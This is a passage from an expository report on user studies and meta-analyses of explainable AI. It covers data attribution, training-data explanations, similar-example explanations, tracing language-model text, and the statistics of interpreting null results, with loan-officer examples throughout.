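| Unfamiliarity score | The applicant closely resembles past borrowers | None, and it may reassure her |

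Every display would be the same if the fourth borrower really had defaulted. The officer can use influence scores to find the record that matters, but has to open the file to learn that it is wrong.

The training examples that most influence a prediction may not resemble the case being predicted. When Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, some of the pictures that most helped it recognise a particular fish were of dogs. Similar examples are easier to understand, but they may have had little effect on the prediction.

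Four borrowers is an artificially small number, but single examples can matter in larger datasets too. Koh and Liang altered one of the dog-and-fish network's 1,800 training pictures, too slightly for anyone to see, and retrained the network's top layer. By choosing the picture and the alteration separately for each test prediction, they reversed 57% of the 591 predictions that had been correct.

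### Tests without users

Koh and Liang also tested whether influence scores find wrong labels. They reversed the labels of 10% of the 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, then ranked each email by its estimated influence on the model's loss on that email. Checking emails in this order recovered the reversed labels faster than checking them at random or starting with the highest training loss. The inspector was simulated and corrected every reversed label it reached. A human inspector would overlook some and might "correct" labels that were already right.

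The estimates also have to match what happens when someone removes an example and retrains the model. They matched closely for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a neural network, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and each retraining started from the weights it had already learned.

Retraining from random weights would be a harder test, because even two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different networks. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) cites work arguing that removing a single example has no statistically significant effect in modern neural networks. If so, a list of "the five most influential examples" may partly reflect chance variation in one training run. Influence scores for groups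 of examples, such as all the records from one branch, should be more stable, and the developers Nguyen and colleagues surveyed generally preferred them.

Researchers still tend to evaluate newer methods with computational tests. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, report how well their method predicts the effect of removing data, retrieves known sources and selects small training sets. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about what to train a model on. That standard is sensible for developers, but it doesn't measure whether attribution helps a loan officer decide to accept or reject a prediction.

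### What users do with influential examples

Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 31 model developers about what they would want from data attribution. An earlier paper, *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), appears to draw on the same interviews. It reports that end users found it hard to know how far to trust their systems, and that they had not heard of data attribution but liked the idea. This shows demand, but the participants did not use the explanations to judge anything.

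In an experiment on spurious cues by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw influential examples gave sound and flawed models the same median rating. They were not asked about the labels. An arXiv search of papers from January 2025 onwards found no experiment on whether influential examples help people find faulty data or judge predictions. Data attribution therefore appears untested for both purposes, though the search may have missed a study.

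### Do people notice faulty data?

Researchers have done more work on showing users a sample or description of the training data. The idea goes back to datasheets, short documents that Gebru and colleagues proposed to record how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for.

People notice wrong labels if there are enough of them. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of faces from the supposed training data of a system that reads emotions. Half the participants saw only correct labels. The other participants saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong, with happy faces marked as sad and sad faces marked as happy. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the accuracy of the labelling 6.10 and the second rated it 1.77. Correct labels made the data seem more credible, and people who found the data credible reported more trust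 in the system.

That is a reasonable response, but an error rate of 50% is easy to notice. A bank's records might have 2% of their labels wrong, and a small sample would probably contain no mislabelled records. The study measured "behavioural trust" with questionnaire items about willingness to follow the system, so it measured perceived trust rather than reliance.

Good labels also kept some of their effect when they shouldn't have. Some participants saw the system classify two white faces correctly and two Black faces wrongly. Good labels no longer raised these participants' belief in the system's competence, but the labels still made the data seem more credible, which raised their stated willingness to follow the system by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points.

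People are much worse at noticing a skewed dataset whose labels are all correct. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments with 769 people in total, again using an emotion-reading system. In some versions the happy faces in the training data were white and the sad ones Black, and in others every face was white. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias. Those who did mainly noticed it when they saw the system make more mistakes on Black faces. Black participants were more likely to spot the problem in the data, but often only when the sad faces were Black.

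The difference between these results makes sense, because anyone can see that a smiling face labelled "sad" is wrong, but each picture in a skewed dataset is fine by itself. To see the fault, people have to compare the groups and know that a model could learn race as a shortcut. A table showing how many faces of each race have each label might make that easier. Chen and Sundar cite an earlier study in which demographic information about training data helped users identify biases.

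Information about data can also raise trust, whether or not that trust is warranted. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, participants expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more when they saw signs of racial diversity among the faces in the data or the people who labelled them. Healthcare experts in *EXMOS* (2024) said that learning about problems in the data gave them more confidence in the predictions. They may have valued the honesty, or assumed that whoever found the problems had dealt with them.

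Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, found that detailed descriptions of a dataset raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding among 32 participants, but also required more mental effort. According to *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a page about the same study, every participant received some description. The study therefore compared longer with shorter documentation, and it can't show what documentation adds to having none.

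The accuracy of users' critiques is a better measure of whether they can judge the data. Anik and Bunt (2024), in *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, asked 39 people to critique an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format could affect how accurate their critiques were. But again both groups had an explanation, so the study could not compare them with people who had none. None of these studies measured whether documentation helped people accept correct predictions and override wrong ones.

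### Similar examples and their missing labels

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* tested both similar examples and feature-based explanations in an experiment with 274 people. Participants named the species in 12 photographs of birds, saw the AI's answer for each and could then change their own. The AI was right on seven of the 12. The feature-based explanations were SHAP maps, and the examples were the two training pictures most similar to the photograph by the network's measure.

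| Shown with the AI's answer | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 66.9% |
| SHAP map | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 65.5% |
| Similar pictures | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 65.4% |
| Similar pictures with SHAP | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 63.4% |

The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from average rates. Showing similar pictures lowered c, but d′ was no higher than with the AI's answer alone.

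In a second task, participants used only the explanation to guess the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and both similar pictures showed the species it had named, people guessed its answer correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than with an equally good SHAP map. The pictures helped people identify the AI's answer, but this doesn't mean they helped people recognize that it was wrong.

Similar cases did improve decisions in a small study by Valerie Chen and colleagues. That study showed the true answer and the AI's prediction for each example, while the bird study deliberately left these labels out to keep the information comparable with SHAP. This difference could explain the conflicting results.

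An experiment that varied only the labels would settle this, and it could include some wrong labels to see whether people catch them. Until then, the favourable result depends on a think-aloud study of 26 people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) already uses that study as a human benchmark for testing whether AI models can stand in for study participants, although 26 people is a small sample for that purpose.

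### Tracing a language model's text

Influence functions require too much computation to run over the trillions of words used to train a large language model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the training data for text that matches the model's answer. Searching the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo, an open model, takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
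2. Keep the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long or contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each and rank them by relevance to the conversation.

If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document containing the same words and check the document's source. But a popular myth would also match many documents. Liu and colleagues caution that a match isn't evidence that the statement is true, or proof that the document caused the model to write it.

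In the researchers' human evaluation, one expert rated the relevance of documents for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The researchers later improved the settings using a language model as the judge. Neither evaluation tested whether users can tell true answers from false ones, and an arXiv search covering January 2025 onwards found no user study of tracing answers to training text.

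The closest available evidence comes from studies of tools that link answers to outside sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) matches the claims in a language model's answer to evidence in scholarly papers. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the model with this tool than with an ordinary interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on the model did not differ significantly (p = 0.31). The study may have been too small to detect a useful change in behaviour. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust did not always match the answers' objective quality.

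### Inputs unlike the training data

The simplest way to score an input's unfamiliarity is to measure its distance from the nearest training examples. If 95% of past borrowers are within two units of their nearest neighbour and a new applicant is five units away, the bank can warn the officer that the training data contains few people like her. The prediction may still be right, and the seasonal worker's case shows that a model can also make a bad prediction for a familiar input.

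RETRO-VIZ relies partly on such distances, but its user study did not cover whether forecasts were correct. Two arXiv searches found no experiment that warned people about unfamiliar inputs and measured their reliance, but the searches were not exhaustive. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) ran large randomised experiments in which people made decisions about unfamiliar cases with an AI's help, but it tested interactive explanations rather than warnings. It found clear differences between familiar and unfamiliar cases and recommends including both in future studies.

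Written explanations could make users more likely to trust unreliable predictions. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, judged whether another model's predictions were reliable. Adding a written explanation raised their accuracy from 95% to 98% on familiar inputs but lowered it from 30% to 15% on unfamiliar ones, because they called even more of the unreliable predictions reliable. Both judges are old models by now, and people may respond differently, which would be easy to test by running the same experiment with loan officers.

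## What the pooled studies show

Heat maps helped factory workers override wrong predictions, while chatbots that explained loan predictions led people to accept more wrong ones. Results vary so much that a reader can find an experiment to support almost any view of explanations. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of all the studies on the same question, so the conclusion doesn't depend on any single experiment.

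### How a meta-analysis works

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so the analyst first converts each result to a common scale. The usual one for experiments with two groups is the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In one experiment, people who guessed others' incomes with AI advice averaged 70% accuracy, and people who also saw explanations averaged 73%. The standard deviation was 10.6 points, so the SMD was 3 ÷ 10.6, or 0.28. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

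The analyst then averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Analysts in this field usually use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies and estimates the average effect.

Heterogeneity is the variation in those true effects. The most common measure of it is I², the share of the variation between results that chance in sampling people doesn't account for:

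I² = (Q − df) ÷ Q

Q adds up how far each result lies from the average, relative to its precision, and df is the number of results minus one. If Q is 23.24 for 11 results, I² is (23.24 − 10) ÷ 23.24, or 57%. I² can be high even when effects differ only slightly, because large studies have little random error, so small real differences can make up much of the variation between their results. A prediction interval is easier to interpret because it gives the range where the true effect in a new study would probably fall.

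### Why counting significant results misleads

A simpler way to summarise studies is vote counting, which means counting how many found a statistically significant benefit, but it can hide a real effect. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations, and 20 teams each test it with 50 people per group. Each team has about a 17% chance of a significant result, so three or four will probably report a benefit and the rest will report no effect. A vote count would suggest that the explanation doesn't help. Pooling the same 20 experiments would give an estimate of about 0.2, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.29.

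Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and listed which ones found a positive effect of explanations compared with no explanation. For trust, they listed nine papers with positive results and nine with mixed or non-positive results, with one paper in both groups. For the performance of people working with AI, the counts were nine and three, again with one paper in both groups.

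The meta-analyses suggest that explanations raise trust more reliably than they improve decisions, although these figures suggest the opposite if each paper counts equally. Such a count can mislead: only one of the nine papers in the non-positive column for trust found that explanations lowered it. Another found that they raised trust in simulated driving but not with real-world data, and a third found that they raised trust measured by behaviour but not self-reported trust.

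### Stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. If the correlation came from experiments where half the participants saw explanations, it would equal a standardized mean difference (SMD) of about 0.4. On a five-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, this would be a rise of about 0.3 points.

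I² was 78%, but the true correlations vary only moderately across studies. Based on the reported variance, about 95% of them should lie between 0.01 and 0.38, so the relationship is nearly always positive, though too weak to matter in some settings.

The paper has several weaknesses. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis had a rule excluding qualitative studies without statistics, but they do not explain how they obtained correlations from the 30 they kept. They also dropped any study that lacked the statistics they needed. If researchers who found no effect were less likely to report full statistics, the average correlation is too high.

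The reporting is also careless. The Z-value, which measures how far the correlation is from zero relative to its uncertainty, is 17.126 in a table but 7.68 in the text. Only 17.126 fits the reported interval, since a Z-value of 7.68 would imply an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.24. The correlation is "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the results section, and "weak" is correct by the paper's own scale.

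A more basic problem is that the analysis pools experiments that add or remove explanations with surveys that ask people how explainable and trustworthy they find a system. In a survey, people who like a system may rate it highly on both. The correlation is decent evidence that stated trust and explainability go together, but weaker evidence that adding an explanation raises trust. The analysis also combines trust in correct predictions with trust in wrong ones.

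### Decision accuracy

Three other meta-analyses pooled results on people's task performance instead of their trust in the AI. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine usable articles. Only six compared AI advice with and without explanations, which gave 11 comparisons and 999 observations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, drew on 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in the same comparison. Both covered classification tasks and left out experiments where the same people worked with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the other.

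In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked more broadly whether people and AI together outperform whichever is better alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, some with explanations and some without.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome pooled | Compared with | SMD (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Accuracy with AI advice and explanations | AI advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
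| Haag | Accuracy with AI advice and explanations | AI advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Accuracy with AI advice and explanations | No help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| Haag | Accuracy with AI advice and explanations | No help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Performance with AI help of any kind | No help | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
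| Vaccaro and colleagues | Performance with AI help of any kind | Better of person and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |

People who get AI advice with explanations do much better than people who get neither, but most of that gain comes from the advice. Only comparisons with people who get AI advice alone isolate the effect of the explanations, and in those comparisons the average effect is below 0.1.

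In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled for this comparison, the standard deviation of accuracy among people who saw explanations ranged from about 5 to 12 percentage points, so an SMD of 0.09 corresponds to between half a point and one point. A loan officer who decides 100 applications would get at most about one more right, and fewer than two more even at the top of Haag's interval.

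Part of that small benefit may come from flawed experiments. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The average effect was 0.28 in the four high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones (95% interval −0.04 to 0.14). Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval, from −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero.

The small average effect is fairly stable. When Haag removed the five most unusual comparisons, the estimate was 0.10 and I² fell from 50% to 15%. Most of the disagreement thus came from those five, and the remaining comparisons were consistent with a similar small effect.

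Explanations may still make a larger difference in a particular setting. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, so a new study could find substantial harm or substantial benefit. In the study that includes the income task, rule-based explanations clearly lowered accuracy, from 63.9% to 60%, when people predicted who would reoffend. With the same kind of explanation, accuracy on the income task rose from 70% to 73%, but that could have been chance. The largest benefit, an SMD of 1.36, came from a group of only 15 people who saw examples while choosing insulin doses.

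The two meta-analyses also define an explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation, and two of their 11 comparisons, including the one with the most weight, tested only confidence scores. Bansal and colleagues showed confidence even in their simplest AI condition, so under this definition their experiment has no group with advice alone and contributes only to the comparison with unaided people. Haag treats advice with a confidence score as advice without an explanation. Neither average therefore clearly shows whether an explanation adds anything to a confidence score.

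Haag also compared types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). A direct test found no significant difference between the types (p = 0.49). Only the effect for attributions is statistically significant on its own, but the other two intervals also include 0.11, so this doesn't show that attributions work better.

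### Did explanations help people and AI outperform either alone?

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. They suggest that researchers give both less attention. Their evidence is less direct than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations also differ from those without them in tasks, models and participants.

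Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, with an average SMD of 0.46. They did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was more accurate. One set of experiments used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the argument that an explanation helps only users who have some knowledge to check it against.

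In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 370 results and argued that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback.

When people were given explanations but no feedback, person-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average SMD of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the average was 0.3, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. People may need to see the outcomes to learn which signs in an explanation go with wrong predictions.

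This idea is promising but has little support. Only 24 of the 370 results had both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Berger and colleagues say that experiments need to vary feedback directly. Feedback would also be hard to provide in a bank, where a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### Reviews that count studies

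Some reviews do not pool results. Raees and Papangelis classified the effects on appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Interventions improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six, which leaves at least four unclassified. A vote count like this can't show how large the effects were or whether the six studies with no explicit effect were big enough to detect one.

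The tally also covers influences other than explanations. The helpful interventions included asking for a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they accept advice. The harmful influences included difficult tasks and a bad first impression of the AI. In their summary, Raees and Papangelis list one deductive, rule-based type of explanation among the helpful interventions, and feature-based and example-based explanations under "no effect". Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so the tally provides little evidence about professionals using a real system.

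Clinicians are the main professional group with reviews of their own. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) examined whether explanations give clinicians enough trust to use AI without making them defer to it when it is wrong. According to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, their review found mixed effects. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could increase trust, while confusing or demanding ones could have no effect or reduce it.

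A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covers decision-making as well as trust. It accepts studies that compare an explanation method with either another method or unexplained AI. Only comparisons with unexplained AI can show that explanations help. As Rong and colleagues point out, a comparison between methods will always rank one first, even if none is better than no explanation.

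### How trust can rise without better decisions

The pooled results for trust and for decisions are compatible. Rong and colleagues note that what people report often correlates only weakly with what they do, so a rise in stated trust may change behaviour very little.

A rough calculation suggests that explanations have little effect on how often people follow an AI's predictions. Explainability has a correlation of 0.196 with stated trust, and in one experiment described earlier, self-reported trust had a correlation of 0.43 with how often people followed the AI. If explanations affected behaviour only through stated trust, their correlation with following the AI would be 0.196 × 0.43, or about 0.08, which is equivalent to a standardised mean difference of about 0.17. If acceptance rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, explanations would lead a loan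 officer to accept about 2.5 more predictions in every 100.

If the model is right 80% of the time, and the 2.5 extra predictions she accepts are right just as often, then on average 2 of them are right and 0.5 are wrong, so she makes a net 1.5 more correct decisions.

The correlations come from different studies and the standard deviation is invented, so this shows that the results can be consistent with each other, but not that trust works this way. It also shows that a gain of about a point in accuracy, like the one Haag found, could come entirely from people accepting more predictions from good models, without getting any better at recognising wrong ones.

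None of these meta-analyses pooled acceptance rates separately for correct and wrong predictions, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Berger and colleagues found few public datasets that include each participant's answer to each case, and they urge researchers to share such data. Researchers could then calculate d′ for every experiment and pool those values instead of accuracy.

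## How to tell an untested method from one that has failed

A meta-analysis can include only methods that researchers have tested with people, and they have never tested most explanation methods that way. If a popular method is untested, a vendor can correctly say that nobody has shown it to fail, and a critic can correctly say that nobody has shown it to work. Neither claim helps a bank decide whether to buy the method.

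### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints. Of the 18,254 papers they found on explainable AI, they counted 128 (0.7%) that reported a study with people. Nauta and colleagues had put the share at one in five, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues put it at 11% in *Position* (2026).

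| Survey | Papers covered | How the researchers found user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced an explanation method, 2014 to 2020 | Examined each paper | 1 in 5 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability at three machine-learning conferences, 2023 and 2024 | Had a language model answer questions about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with certain keywords in the title or abstract | Searched for more keywords, then read the 253 matches | 0.7% |

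The disagreement is partly due to counting different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, so each had something to test. The Scopus search included any paper whose title or abstract contained "XAI" or a phrase such as "interpretable machine learning". That would include a paper that applies SHAP to a model of crop yields and makes no claim about users.

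The keywords for user studies were also too narrow. A paper matched only if its title or abstract had "human", "user" or a close variant just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that described "a user study with 300 participants" would not match. Suh and colleagues read the 253 papers that did match and treated the other 18,001 as having no test with people. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues analysed 82 user studies from healthcare alone, so a count of 128 for the whole literature is almost certainly a serious undercount.

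Suh and colleagues argue that even if their 0.7% figure were ten times too low, the true rate would be only 7%. That is a fair defence of their main point, that most papers on explainable AI include no test with people, but the exact figure mostly reflects how they searched.

The 11% is closer to what a reader wants to know, but it is also rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. A 12% error rate could easily distort a figure of 11%. The researchers also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

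The comparison between faithfulness tests and user studies is more reliable because the gap is so large. By the same procedure, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, five times as many as ran user studies. Machine-learning researchers usually check an explanation against the model without testing it with the people who have to use it.

Only 2% of the 617 papers, roughly a dozen, were about data attribution. If one in nine of those had included a user study, there would be one or two such studies in total. The lack of experiments on whether influential examples help people is therefore about what one would expect for a neglected topic, and isn't a sign that the method performs badly.

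Many existing user studies wouldn't answer the loan officer's question. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many measured little more than whether participants found the method explainable or preferred it to a plainly worse one. The share of papers that measure whether people accept correct predictions and override wrong ones must therefore be lower than any figure in the table.

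Practitioners rarely test explanations in user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Twenty (58.8%) wanted to enhance trust, but only four of the 34 (11.8%) ran a user study. Fifteen said the explanations had helped significantly, but at least 11 of them had not run a user study to support that opinion. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge was more common than running a user study.

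### What a null result can rule out

Suppose researchers show users a wrong prediction, and 60% of those given an explanation spot the error, compared with 55% of those without one. With 50 users in each group, the difference is not statistically significant. A real benefit could go undetected in groups this small, so the result doesn't show that the explanation fails to help.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

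(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n is the number of users per group. The result is 5 ± 19 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 14 points of harm to 24 points of benefit.

To interpret that interval, the bank has to decide on the smallest improvement that would make the explanation worth using. If it chooses 10 points, the experiment is inconclusive, because the interval contains both 10 and zero.

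The experiment was never likely to settle the matter. Its power is the chance that it would find a statistically significant result if there were a real benefit of a given size. If the explanation really raised the rate from 55% to 65%, a study with 50 users per group would detect this only about 18% of the time. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The number of users needed per group is then:

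n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For 65% against 55%, that gives roughly 370 users per group.

Now suppose a larger experiment has 2,000 users per group, of whom 56% spot the error with the explanation and 55% without it. This difference isn't significant either, but the interval runs from about −2 to +4 points, which rules out a benefit of 10 points. Equivalence testing is based on this idea. Researchers fix a margin before seeing the data, then check whether the effect lies inside it. An ordinary equivalence test sets a limit in both directions, but someone who only wants to know if an explanation is worth using can look at just the upper one.

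Showing that a method fails takes about as many people as showing that it works. If the explanation had no effect, researchers would need about 390 users per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point benefit. This calculation assumes one answer per user. Most experiments collect several answers from each person, which narrows the confidence interval, but less than the same number of answers from different people would.

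The choice of 10 points also matters a great deal, because a much smaller gain can be worth having. Say a bank handles 1,000 applications a month and its model gets 200 of them wrong. If a chart on the officers' screens helps them spot one percentage point more of these errors, without leading them to override more of the correct predictions, the bank avoids two more mistakes a month. At $5,000 a mistake, that saves $10,000 a month, which could easily cover the cost of the chart. But an experiment would need about 39,000 users per group to detect a gain of one point. By that standard, nearly every null result on explanations is inconclusive, and only pooled results come close to the required precision.

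Researchers sometimes predict that an explanation will make no difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large pre-registered experiment with explanations written by a language model at three levels of persuasiveness. One of its hypotheses was that people would decide about equally well with a neutral explanation and with the prediction alone. A non-significant difference would not confirm this, because a small or noisy experiment can produce one even when people do decide better with one than with the other. The researchers would also have to set a margin, the largest difference that still counts as equal.

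A null result is more convincing if something else in the same experiment did help. In the survey by Labarta and colleagues, confidence scores raised accuracy to about 70%, so people could judge those photographs better than chance. An impossible task therefore can't explain why accuracy was only 53% with integrated gradients. If accuracy is no better than chance in every condition, the explanations may be useless, or nothing could have helped with the task.

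### Two experiments from 2026

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed their conclusions between versions of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The April version presented the results as a "Persuasion Paradox", in which explanations convince people without making them more accurate. The August revision is more cautious, which is warranted given the numbers.

In the main puzzle experiment, 100 students, 20 in each condition, attempted ten visual puzzles, choosing the shape that completes each pattern. The AI's answer was right on six. When it was wrong, people who also saw an explanation by a language model answered correctly 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's predicted probabilities. A test across the conditions gave p = .055, so this difference is not strong evidence against explanations.

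Each condition had 20 people and four wrong predictions, which gives 80 answers to wrong predictions, so the percentages correspond to 13 and 30 right answers. The gap would have an interval of about 8 to 35 points if all of those answers were independent, but they aren't, because each person gave four of them and everyone in a condition saw the same four wrong predictions. The gap also compares explanations with the format that turned out best, and picking the best of several formats after seeing the results exaggerates its lead. Even a reliable gap would show only that probabilities work better than explanations. Testing whether explanations help at all requires comparing them with the prediction alone, and Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the prediction alone and any format.

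The revision also dropped one comparison from the test. Cohen and colleagues had calculated how well people would have done if they had accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept their own. This policy scored highest, but no group of participants used it. The researchers had calculated its score from the answers of the people who saw probabilities, so including it in a test between groups counted those people twice. They now treat it only as a benchmark.

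A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how a measured change of exactly zero can still be weak evidence of no effect. In it, 27 students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. The analysis covered 206 cases in which the student and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.67% of the time after seeing its answer, and this figure did not change after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation was followed by a slight fall in accuracy, from 64.81% to 62.04%. Cohen and colleagues tested whether the effect of explanations depended on the AI being right and estimated an odds ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.86, which is wide enough to allow a large difference in either direction. They had not calculated the experiment's power in advance, and they advise treating its null results with caution.

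*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides much better evidence. Its 240 participants each judged whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right on 12 of the cars. Half of the participants saw explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% | 1.26 (1.07 to 1.50) |
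| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Correct decisions overall | 62.5% | 65.4% | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.33) |

If the baseline rate of overriding wrong advice is 40%, an odds ratio between 0.69 and 1.20 means that explanations could have changed that rate by anything from −8.5 to +4.4 percentage points. Someone who needs a 10-point improvement can conclude that these explanations failed, but the same result doesn't settle whether they provide a three-point improvement. A claim that explanations "failed" therefore means little unless the person making it says how much improvement would have counted as success.

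Whether a method has failed also depends on which effect is in question. Explanations probably did improve decisions overall, by about three points, although the two-sided interval only just reaches 1. The measure of how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, d′, also rose from about 0.27 to 0.35, but the researchers' test for a different effect on correct and wrong advice was not significant (p = .387). They warn against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart, but the p-value isn't evidence that explanations don't help with this either.

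The paper is unusually careful about what its experiment could detect. It reports an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.7 points on overall accuracy, or 5.9 points when comparing only two of its four groups. It treats smaller observed differences as limits on how large the effect could be, "not as evidence of absence". If every user study included a statement like this, far fewer null results would be ambiguous.

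### Five verdicts

The table below lists five verdicts on whether a method helps users answer one of the ten rubric questions. Each verdict applies only to the stated method, question, task and kind of user, and each example is a single result.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | No study has put the question to users with and without the method | Warnings that an input is unlike the training data, as a guide to whether the prediction is right |
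| Proxy evidence only | No such study, but a formula, a simulated user or an opinion survey points one way | Influence functions for finding wrong labels, tested with a simulated inspector |
| Inconclusive | A study with users whose interval includes both no benefit and a useful one | Showing the model's full reasoning on exam questions |
| Demonstrated failure | A study whose interval lies entirely below the smallest useful benefit | Explanations for overriding wrong used-car advice, if 10 points is the smallest useful benefit |
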